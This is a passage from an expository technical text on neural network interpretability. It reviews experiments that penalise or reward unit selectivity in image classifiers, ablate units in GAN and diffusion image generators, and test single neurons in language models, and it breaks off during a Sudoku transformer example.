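These self-repair experiments all used language models, and their results don't carry over directly to the image classifiers of 2018. A unit in AlexNet's fc7 layer feeds straight into the class scores, so no later unit can compensate for its removal. If removing a selective unit there does little harm, either its contribution was small or other units gave the right class enough support to score highest without it.

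## Does a network need selective units to perform well?

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to use it, so it can't show whether the network had to develop selective units to perform well. Two tiny networks that distinguish cats from dogs illustrate this.

The one-unit network has a unit with activation 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and it answers "cat" when the unit is active. The unit's selectivity index is 1. The two-unit network has a unit A, with activation 1.1 for cats and 1.0 for dogs, and a unit B, with 1.0 for cats and 1.1 for dogs. Each unit has an index of about 0.05 (0.1/2.1). But the network answers "cat" whenever A − B is positive, so it is always right too.

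Removing the selective unit from the one-unit network makes it mistake every cat for a dog. Removing A from the two-unit network does the same, because −B is always negative. The task doesn't require a selective unit, since the two-unit network does it without one, but the one-unit network depends on the one it has. To test whether real networks need selective units, researchers can train them with more or less selectivity.

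### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos did this in 2020 by adding selectivity to the loss that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity.

Morcos and colleagues also used cross-entropy to measure damage. The researcher chooses α. A negative value penalises selectivity, a positive value rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. With α = −1, for example, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the total loss if cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

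The mean is taken within each layer and then across layers, so that deep layers, which have more units, don't dominate the result. The mean excludes the output layer, where units have to be class-selective because each one represents a class.

Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, and a ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts.

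| Network | Selectivity in ordinary training | Selectivity after suppression | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

In ResNet18, accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, a gain far larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy started to fall only when mean selectivity dropped to about 0.10. The results support the claim that networks learn more selectivity than they need. They are weaker evidence that selectivity is generally harmful, because the gain appeared in only one of the three networks.

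The effect also depended on the layer. Suppressing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. Suppressing it in the final three layers lowered ResNet20's accuracy and raised ResNet18's by less than half a point, and only when the suppression was mild. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where removing selective channels also did the most damage in ResNet-50.

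### Did the selectivity only move?

A network could avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from individual units into a combination of them. In the two-unit network, neither unit is selective, but the difference A − B is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. Adding 0.1 to make the lowest value zero gives 0.2 and 0, for a selectivity index of 1.

Constant background activity can also lower a unit's selectivity index without changing the information the unit carries. If a unit's mean activation is 3 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the others, adding 7 to both means lowers its index from 0.5 to 2/18, or about 0.11. No information is lost, because later layers can subtract the 7.

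Leavitt and Morcos ran two checks that bear on these loopholes. One used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations, rescaling and constant shifts. If suppression had only rotated the selectivity into combinations of units, a low-selectivity network should have resembled an ordinary network about as closely as it resembled another low-selectivity network. It resembled the ordinary network less, at every strength of suppression except the weakest one in ResNet18. So suppression changed the activations in a way that rotation can't explain, although this check doesn't show that the change was a loss of selectivity.

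In the other check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for hidden selectivity directly by searching each layer for the set of perpendicular combinations of units with the highest mean selectivity. They shifted each combination so that its lowest activation was zero, which also removed any constant background. The highest selectivity they could find fell as suppression grew stronger, so the networks had lost selectivity in combinations as well as in single units.

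In the last two convolutional layers of both ResNet18 and ResNet20, however, the highest selectivity that combinations of units could reach was about the same however strong the suppression. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output protects these layers. This makes sense because the class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, and an accurate network needs those sums to separate the classes. The experiment therefore shows that single units near the output can be much less selective, but not that these layers can do without class-selective combinations.

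### Selectivity early in training

Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues used the same penalty but varied when it began, and they tracked selectivity while ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply within the first fifth of the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four modules, but stayed high in the last, at about 0.7.

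The team then suppressed selectivity in the first three modules, with α = −20. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy, which had not recovered after 60 epochs. Accuracy was almost as high as in ordinary training if the penalty began one to five epochs later. A mild penalty of α = −1 made little difference even from the start, which is compatible with the earlier results for ResNet18.

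Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units early in training are critical to its success, but one of their own experiments weakens this conclusion. When they applied the strong penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20. A network can evidently miss the early burst of selectivity and still learn well, as long as the suppression later stops.

Ablations during training gave some further evidence that selective units play a role early in training. In two of the first three modules, removing the most selective units did relatively more damage in the early epochs than later. But at every stage, removing random units did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

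The team tentatively attributes the burst to late layers reusing class information from early layers as a crude first solution, because early and late modules respond very similarly at the beginning of training. The selective units that remain in the early layers of a finished network would then be left over from that period, which would help explain why Morcos and colleagues could remove so many of them with little effect. However, the similarity between modules is only indirect evidence for this explanation.

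### Training networks to be more selective

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks Leavitt and Morcos trained, even at the smallest reward they tried. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%, half its usual level.

The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the loss of accuracy. A strong reward for selectivity left some of ResNet20's units permanently inactive, but accuracy still fell with an activation function that prevents this. Most of ResNet20's units also still responded to more than 80% of images after the network had lost 5 points of accuracy, so most had not gained high selectivity scores by responding to only a handful of images.

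Two other studies from 2020 trained class-specific units in the last layer before the output, with much better results. *Towards Class-Specific Unit* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2020) changed the target probabilities that the network learns to match. Normally the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Their method gives the right class slightly less than 1 and the remainder to the wrong class with the lowest current predicted probability.

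Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a plane as 90% plane, 7% bird, 2% ship and 1% cat. The remainder goes to cat, the least likely class, until cat overtakes ship, and then it goes to ship. Repeated over training, this makes all the wrong classes about equally likely, so the units that feed the output no longer indicate which other classes the plane resembles. The selectivity index of these units clustered around 1, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 after ordinary training.

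Accuracy was higher than in ordinary training in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. ResNet18, for example, improved from 94.94% to 95.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.44% to 85.42% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Some of the gain may come from the softer targets rather than selectivity. Label smoothing, which divides a little probability among all the classes, raised accuracy on STL-10 to 84.03% with about the same selectivity as ordinary training.

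Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, used gates instead. Each filter in the last convolutional layer has a gate for every class, with a value between 0 and 1. In some training epochs, the network multiplies each filter's activation by its gate for the image's true class, so a filter whose gate for planes is 0 can't help recognise a plane in those epochs. A penalty on the total of the gates encourages each filter to serve only one or a few classes. The trained network runs without gates.

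On CIFAR-10, the gated training gave an accuracy of 91.92%, compared with 91.69% for ordinary training. On ImageNet it gave 67.84%, compared with 69.76%. That loss of 1.9 points isn't negligible, although Liang and colleagues describe the results as comparable. Part of the reason may be that the layer had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes, so there weren't enough for each class to have its own.

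These results are hard to reconcile with those of Leavitt and Morcos. One difference is that both class-specific methods left the earlier layers free to develop features that many classes share. This can't fully explain the conflict, because accuracy fell even when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in only the final three layers. Another difference is that their reward counts selectivity for any class, so it doesn't ensure that every class gets enough useful units, whereas the class-specific methods tie training to each image's correct class. It is unclear which difference matters more.

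#### Does selectivity need more units?

Work on language models, which examines selectivity for concepts rather than image classes, suggests that selectivity reduces performance less when a network has more units. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that small artificial networks developed more single-concept neurons when they had more neurons per layer. When each input contained few features, changing which solution training reached also produced more of these neurons without reducing performance.

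Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found a similar trade-off in a model trained on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on a signal at any one time. The model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text about as well as an ordinary model, which had 1,024.

To measure how interpretable the neurons were, the team had another language model describe what activates each one, then use the description to pick out new texts that activate it. Guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the ordinary model with similar performance. An ordinary model with all 8,192 neurons scored 0.667, so the limit on active neurons accounted for most of the improvement.

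*Learning from Emergence* (2023) instead proposes suppressing single-concept neurons during training, on the grounds that they are sparser in larger models, which perform better. In one comparison, switching off a neuron for French text raised the loss more in a smaller model than in a larger one.

However, large models can still have highly selective neurons even when these make up a smaller share of the total. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) looked for neurons that respond alike in independently trained models. Their number grew roughly as the total neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many matches, so the matching share would fall by 60%. Yet the matching neurons became more selective as models grew. The study compared existing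 models without changing their training, so it can't show that selectivity helped them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it as unsettled whether training should encourage or inhibit single-concept neurons.

### Needing a unit is different from needing selectivity

The low-selectivity networks don't show that the selective units in ordinary networks do nothing, for the reason the cat and dog networks illustrate. In a real network, Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, the waterfall unit was necessary for recognising half of the test images of waterfalls, whether or not another AlexNet could have recognised them without such a unit.

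Training affects how much a class depends on particular units. Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network failed to recognise planes after they removed the filters most closely tied to that class. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that were most active for planes. The two networks were about equally accurate before the removals, so their overall accuracy did not reveal this difference.

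The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Liang and colleagues chose the filters by their gates in one network and by their average activity in the other. Highly active filters may respond to many classes, and the ordinary network may have kept other filters that were more useful for recognising planes. Still, the result fits how the gates work, since they stop most filters from learning to help recognise planes and so leave few that can take over when the plane filters are removed.

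Training can also concentrate a language model's behaviours in a few components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with most weights set to zero. Simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, required about 16 times fewer connections than in an ordinary model with a similar loss. Removing the few components used for a task severely damaged performance on it, while keeping only those components preserved it. At a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the models less capable, although larger models could be both more capable and easier to interpret.

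A network can become more dependent on a few units without any change in selectivity. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) arranged the units of an image classifier on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units. For each class they tested, they took the 16 units most active for that class and copied their activations from an image of the class into the network while it processed a different image. They compared the effect on the class scores with the effect of copying the activations of 16 random units.

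In ordinary networks, the chosen units had 1.68 times the effect of random ones. With the strongest penalty, this ratio rose to 2.79, but the average selectivity of single units hardly changed (0.234 and 0.236, on a scale from 0 to 1). The evidence is modest because there were only three networks per setting, and with each network counted once, the increase in the ratio was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Accuracy also fell by 1.6 points.

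### No accuracy figures for single classes

The studies that trained networks to be more or less selective compare them by overall accuracy. None reports how the change in training affected accuracy on each class, so the average could again hide a large loss on one class. For example, suppressing selectivity lowered ResNet20's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 points, which could come from a 20-point drop on just one of the ten classes.

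Liang and colleagues show results for each class, but only after removing filters. Ranadive and colleagues come closest to a comparison by class. They counted how often ResNet-50 predicted each class and found that suppressing selectivity from the start of training made the network over-predict the five classes it chose most in the early epochs. This imbalance, which later disappeared, suggests that suppression temporarily affects classes unevenly, but the counts don't show how many predictions were correct.

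Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting, which would be enough for a proper comparison like the one Hooker and colleagues made for pruning.

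## Why do objects disappear from generated images when a few units are switched off?

The later layers of an image generator build the picture from signals in its middle layers, where some units carry much of the signal for one kind of object. If researchers set those units to zero, the generator draws the scene with fewer trees or without curtains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Morcos and colleagues that single units hardly matter. They removed one unit at a time and measured the loss over all classes, whereas the best-known of the image-generator experiments removed about 20 units together and counted the pixels of one kind of object.

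### How a generator makes an image

The early experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, 2025). Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies its images as real more often. This requires photographs but no labels. After training, the generator can produce images without the discriminator.

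The generator in Bau and colleagues (2020) turns 512 random numbers into an image of 256 × 256 pixels through 15 convolutional layers. The fourth layer has 512 units with feature maps of only 8 × 8 positions, and later layers enlarge the maps to the size of the image. In *GAN Dissection*, an earlier study of a living-room generator, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found almost no units in the first layer that matched objects. Many units in the fourth to seventh layers matched objects, while units in the last layers matched edges, colours and materials.

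Ablating a tree unit in a generator can change the picture itself, because the unit helps produce it. A tree unit in a classifier responds to a tree already in the photograph, so ablating it can change the label but not the photograph. A generator's image doesn't exist until the last layer has finished, so a unit in the fourth layer counts as a tree unit if the places where it is active match the places where trees appear in the finished image. Researchers measure this match with network dissection, using a segmentation network to mark the trees.

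Many units usually match the same object. In the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in the fourth layer matched sofas. In a dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units in the third layer matched tables or parts of tables. One of those units had an IoU of 0.34 with tables, although the tables varied in colour, material and shape.

### Finding the units that produce an object

A unit can match an object without helping to produce it. To test for a causal role, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units on and off and measured the average causal effect:

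average causal effect = object pixels with the units forced on − object pixels with the units forced off.

Forcing a unit off means setting it to zero, as in the usual ablation, and forcing it on means setting it to its average activation where the object appears. The team averaged the difference in the object's coverage over many images and locations, then divided by the object's usual share of pixels so that rare and common objects are comparable. For example, if trees usually cover 10% of the image, but cover 24% with the units on and 4% with them off, the effect is 20 points divided by 10, or 2.

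The next problem is to choose the units. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. The team instead gave each unit a strength α between 0 and 1 and applied partial interventions:

- partly off: (1 − α) × activation
- partly on: α × k + (1 − α) × activation

If a unit has activation 8, the "on" value k is 12 and the strength α is 0.25, the activation becomes 6 when the unit is partly off and 9 when it is partly on. Because the strengths vary smoothly, optimisation can adjust all 512 together to increase the causal effect. A penalty on large strengths favours small sets of units. The search starts from each unit's IoU with the object, and the team kept the 20 units with the highest final strengths.

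This search looks for units that work together, so it could find a group whose members have little effect alone. It also combines the effects of forcing units on and off, so the 20 units it selects may not be the 20 whose removal would erase the most pixels.

### Objects that vanish and objects that shrink

Bau and colleagues studied a generator of conference-room images, where they found 20 units for each of five kinds of object and removed one set at a time. They measured the share of each object's pixels that disappeared over 1,000 random images. Removing the units for people, curtains or windows erased most of those objects. Removing the units for tables or chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them.

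How hard a kind of object is to remove can depend on the generator. Windows mostly vanished from conference rooms, but in a bedroom generator they were as hard to remove as the conference-room tables and chairs. In some scenes the windows shrank, or similar-looking objects such as paintings took their place.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that it is not optional. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. This is plausible because a generator needs a signal for whether to draw an object only if some of its training images lack that object. But the team didn't test the idea. They removed 20 units in every case, and a simpler explanation may be that chairs depend on more than 20. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training generators on bedrooms with different shares of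 windowless rooms and checking whether windows become easier to remove as that share rises.

The pixel counts also depend on the segmentation network, which was trained on real photographs. The team found that it could make serious errors on distorted images from an older bedroom generator, where it detected sky and ground. If an ablation turned a tree into an unrecognisable smear, the count could record the tree as removed. The published examples mostly look like clean removals, but the counts alone can't show whether a removal was clean.

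### Trees, windows and doors

For the church generator in the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues chose units by how well they matched trees, without searching for the largest causal effect. Removing the 20 best-matching units in the fourth layer cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 random images, so concept selectivity was a useful guide to what these units do. The other 492 units still produced almost half the original number of tree pixels.

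The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. The images are compatible with this, but the later layers may instead have filled the gap with a plausible wall only after the tree signal was gone. Looking for signs of the hidden wall in the intact generator's activations could help distinguish these explanations.

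A single unit's activation can predict whether an object will appear, but not perfectly. In a model that generates kitchen images, a threshold on the activation of unit 314 predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished image would contain a large window, compared with 50% for guessing. But large windows often appeared when the unit was inactive, and ablating it couldn't remove those. Other units presumably produced them, though the team suggests this only as a possibility.

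Forcing units on has different effects in different parts of an image. When Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units at one position in the church generator, a door often appeared in a size and style that suited the building. When they repeated this at every position in 10,000 images, new doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky.

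The 2018 study traced the door signal after the fourth layer. The same intervention caused growing changes in later layers, peaking in the twelfth. By the fourteenth layer, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, describes this as later layers vetoing a door that doesn't fit its surroundings. The measurements show that the later layers treat the same signal differently depending on the context, but not how they suppress it, which the team lists as an open question.

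### What happens to average image quality?

Overall accuracy has a rough counterpart in generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses an image-recognition network to turn each image into a list of features, then compares the features of generated images with those of real ones. For a single feature, the score would be

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

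If a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in generated ones, the score is 1 + 1 = 2, where lower is better. The full version also compares how the features vary together.

To find units that seemed to cause visible flaws, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and picked 20 units whose images had obvious artifacts. They used FID to compare removing these 20 units with removing 20 random ones. People also judged whether the altered images looked more realistic than the originals.

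| Images | FID | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 random units removed | 43.17 | 49.9% |
| 20 artifact units removed | 27.14 | 72.4% |

Removing 20 random units out of 512 made no measurable difference, while removing the artifact units greatly improved the images. The 2019 account reports different scores but the same pattern, with 52.87 for the original images, 52.27 after removing random units and 32.11 after removing artifact units.

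The team tested 10,000 images chosen for high activity in the artifact units, so the improvement is larger than it would be for ordinary images. The flaws in these images could also hide a small change in quality, which makes the test of random units less sensitive.

FID can also barely change when an object disappears, just as overall accuracy can barely change when a class is lost. It compares whole collections of images, so removing every curtain would raise the score only as much as it changed the average features. The FID comparison covers artifact units and random units, but not the units for people, curtains or trees, so it doesn't show whether removing an object's units can erase the object without changing average quality. Bau and colleagues do say that images generated without the tree units looked about as realistic as before.

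### Are generators really different from classifiers?

Generators and classifiers look more alike when the same number of units is removed from each. Removing 20 of 512 units from a classifier left it almost unable to recognise ski resorts, and removing 20 of 512 units from a generator erased about half of the tree pixels from its images of churches. In both cases, researchers chose the units for one target and measured the damage to that target.

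Part of the remaining contrast comes from what the studies measured. Suppose trees cover 20% of every image and an ablation shrinks them to 10%. The pixel count falls by half, but every image still contains a tree, so a yes-or-no test would find no change. Classification accuracy works like the yes-or-no test, and the loss that Morcos and colleagues used averages over all classes. In the classifier, Bau and colleagues measured the effect of the same ablation on one class and on all classes, which gives direct evidence that the choice of outcome matters. The evidence for generators is indirect because Bau and colleagues measured pixels and FID for different sets of units.

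The number of removed units matters too. Bau and colleagues report that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, and removing more tree units shrank the trees further. Neither study gives the average loss of tree pixels from removing just one unit. The generator results therefore don't contradict the finding that removing a single unit often has little effect, and the result for unit 314 suggests that this may also be true in generators.

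Another possible explanation is that the units left after an ablation carry more information about the missing object in a classifier than in a generator. This is conjecture. A classifier can use other evidence in the photograph, such as a ski lift when its snow unit is missing, while a generator has no photograph. But that difference may not be enough by itself, because the layers after an ablation in a VGG-16 receive only what the remaining units pass on, just as the later layers of a generator do. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the same number of units from both kinds of network and measuring how well the remaining ones predict the object.

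Later layers might also counteract changes to earlier units. The door experiment supports this for units that are forced on, but none of these experiments tested whether later layers compensate when units are removed. This could help explain why chairs and bedroom windows persist, but so could redundancy within the fourth layer.

### Diffusion models: important channels that select nothing

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it over several steps, guided by a written prompt. The same network usually runs at every step, so the effects of an ablation can build up, or later steps can partly correct them. Many recent models are diffusion transformers, which divide the image into patches and store a list of numbers for each patch. One position in that list, taken across all patches, is a channel and corresponds roughly to a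 feature map.

In Stable Diffusion 3, a few channels, such as channel 810 out of 1,536, have far larger activations than the rest. In *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set such channels to zero in a single block of the network and compared the results with the original images. Objects, colours and layout stayed much the same, but textures, eyes and hair deteriorated badly. The altered image scored higher than the original in 46% and 51% of comparisons on two automatic measures of how well an image matches its prompt, but in only 3% and 8% on two measures of visual quality. Setting the same number of randomly chosen other channels to zero had almost no visible effect.

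Channel 810 is important but not selective for any object. Its activation stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts and depended mainly on how far the denoising had progressed, so a search for units that respond to a particular concept would miss it. However, zeroing an activation of 150 disturbs the model much more than zeroing a typical one, so the random channels are not a fully matched control. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the same loss of detail with little change in content.

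In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that these channels affect only detail. In five diffusion transformers, they zeroed the channels with the largest average activations in every layer and at every step, using 5,000 images per model. Visual quality and the match with the prompt fell sharply, while zeroing an equal number of the weakest channels had little effect. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gan and colleagues, who disturbed only one block. Varying the number of channels and the number of blocks separately would show where content begins to suffer.

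Turri and colleagues also copied activations from one image into another made with a different prompt. They scored the result by multiplying its similarity to one prompt by its similarity to the other, so a high score requires a match with both. In Qwen-Image, copying the strongest 1,024 channels scored 44.5, compared with 31.5 for the weakest 1,024. In FLUX.1-schnell, the scores were 44.1 and 42.3. So the strongest channels carry content in both models, but in FLUX.1-schnell the weakest carry nearly as much by this measure.

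Average scores can hide changes in diffusion models too. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the positions that receive the most attention from other positions. These are parts of the input rather than units. Across 553 prompts, suppressing the top position didn't make the images match their prompts less well on average, but it changed the images about six times as much as suppressing a random position.

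### Removing a relation, a style or a copied picture

The most controlled of the recent diffusion experiments used models trained on a very simple task. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained networks to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above blue circle". The team then blocked individual attention heads from reading certain words:

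| Head | Words blocked | Outcome measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 8 | Spatial relation | Relation between the shapes | 67% | 33% |
| Layer 4, head 3 | Objects | Correct shapes | 90% | 76% |

Blocking other heads had little effect on either outcome. A single head was therefore largely responsible for placing the shapes, although an attention head is a larger component than a unit. The result also depended on how the model represented words. These figures come from a model that gave each word a random code. When Wang and colleagues used a pretrained language model to encode the prompt, the image model learned to extract information about both the relation and the objects from a single word position.

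In large text-to-image models, removing a concept this way is less reliable. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, searched Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the "neurons" that most affect how well an image matches a concept. They use the term for individual weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the image. Switching off 23 of them removed Van Gogh's style but also damaged unrelated images, such as realistic pictures of men. After the 14 found for "dog" were switched off, the model could still draw dogs. The team suggests that the 23 are also used for other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread over much more of the network. The evidence for both results is a set of example images, with no count of how often each outcome occurred.

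Other work supports the idea that concepts share units. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identified the units that respond to each of 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some pairs of concepts from different categories had an overlap of 0.71, calculated like IoU, which means that if each concept had 100 units, the two would share about 83. The paper concludes that zeroing these units could affect several concepts and recommends retraining them instead.

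*OrthoEraser* (2026) reports a more specific effect. Suppressing selected neurons with its method reduced detections of sensitive content from 646 to 5, far fewer than when a random set of equal size was suppressed in the same way. Amplifying the selected neurons raised detections by only 7%, to 691, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that these neurons are necessary for producing such content than that they can trigger it.

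Some researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in combinations of units. This is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEmnesia* that a concept is often spread over many of these features, which makes it hard to remove. They therefore trained the autoencoder to assign each concept to one feature, which improved the removal of objects.

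A feature that detects an object well may still be a poor means of removing it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that such features located objects reliably, but changing them often pushed the model's activations outside their normal range and caused severe visual flaws. They got much cleaner results by using the features only to find the object, then replacing the activations there with ones from patches without it.

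Some prompts make a diffusion model reproduce an image from its training data almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced several such copies, all of pictures of people, to one neuron in the first layer that takes the prompt as input. When that neuron was switched off, the same prompts produced varied new images.

*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that this kind of removal erases the memorised picture. It found that many text inputs can trigger the same copy, that these inputs can produce quite different activations, and that different methods select different weights for the same image. A neuron can therefore be necessary for copying a picture from one prompt even though the model can still produce the same copy from another input.

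## Do single neurons control particular behaviours in language models?

A single neuron can control a particular behaviour in a language model, but the clearest example is from a small model that only solves Sudoku puzzles. In large general-purpose models, most of the evidence is about groups of neurons, some containing more than a thousand.

Language models are a useful test because they are both generators and classifiers. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as an image classifier does with its classes. Overall performance is usually measured by the average loss over all tokens in a test text, which can hide a lost behaviour as overall accuracy hides a lost class.

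Comparing different types of text can reveal this kind of damage. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) identified 4,157 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (0.9% of the total) that were more active on story-like text, and ablated them together. They measured the rise in loss on 394 texts that people had rated for how story-like they were. The more story-like the text, the more the loss tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.01 for equally large random sets of neurons. An average over all 394 texts would have hidden this difference.

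### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim about a single neuron in a language model comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained an LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the network was trained only to predict the next byte, which is usually one character, one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit's activation classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

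Other units could carry copies of this unit's information about sentiment, so the small gap does not support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that the unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews, which made the reviews mostly positive or mostly negative. The unit can therefore steer the model's writing, although the evidence is sample reviews, with no count of how often fixing the unit worked. They did not ablate the unit, so they did not test whether the model needs it.

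Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how well a classifier could judge sentiment without the neuron:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

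Leaving out the neuron made almost no difference. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of these did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment neuron alone. Although a hundred neurons have an obvious advantage over one, a random hundred would include the sentiment neuron only about 2% of the time, so the other neurons must carry plenty of information about sentiment.

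However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the inputs of a separate classifier, not from the running language model. They then trained a new classifier, which could learn to use other neurons instead. The result shows that the information is redundant, but not whether the language model relies on this neuron when it generates text. To find out, researchers could ablate the neuron while the model continues half-written negative reviews, and count how many turn positive.

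### Neurons for grammar and meaning

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ablated neurons in running models, most of which translated between languages. They ranked the neurons in two ways. For the linguistic ranking, they trained a simple classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the neurons' activations, then ranked the neurons with the largest weights first. For the cross-model ranking, they trained three models on different texts and ranked a neuron highly if its activity closely followed that of some neuron in another model.

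They measured damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Ablating the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Ablating the top neurons in the linguistic ranking did an amount of damage between these two. How informative a neuron was about grammar or meaning therefore partly predicted its importance, but its cross-model rank was a better predictor.

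The study also shows that retraining can hide much of the effect of removing neurons. A classifier using all the neurons of one English-to-French model identified parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. When Dalvi and colleagues silenced all but the top tenth of neurons without retraining the classifier, accuracy fell to 69.8%. When they kept only the bottom tenth, it fell to 15.8%. Retraining the classifier on the same neurons raised these figures to 89.1% and 80.6%, shrinking the gap from 54 percentage points to 8.5. The retrained classifiers may have learned little grammar, since choosing each word's most common part of speech gives 91.6% accuracy. Still, the smaller gap is a reason not to conclude much from the small effect of deleting the sentiment neuron.

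Judging by the classifier's weights, only a couple of neurons carry most of the information about month names, while nouns and verbs involve several dozen each. But BLEU measures the quality of the whole translation, so it can't show whether ablating the month neurons would damage the translation of months in particular.

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) examines the narrower behaviour of choosing a singular or plural verb when the subject came many words earlier. It finds three closely connected units that are central to the circuit for this task.

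### One neuron for one Sudoku cell

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Each token places one digit in one cell, so there are 729 possible placements (81 cells × 9 digits). The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

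A move is forced when the digits already in a cell's row, column and box leave only one possibility. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that 91 of the 3,456 MLP neurons in the last layer are each active when one particular cell has a forced move and inactive otherwise. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

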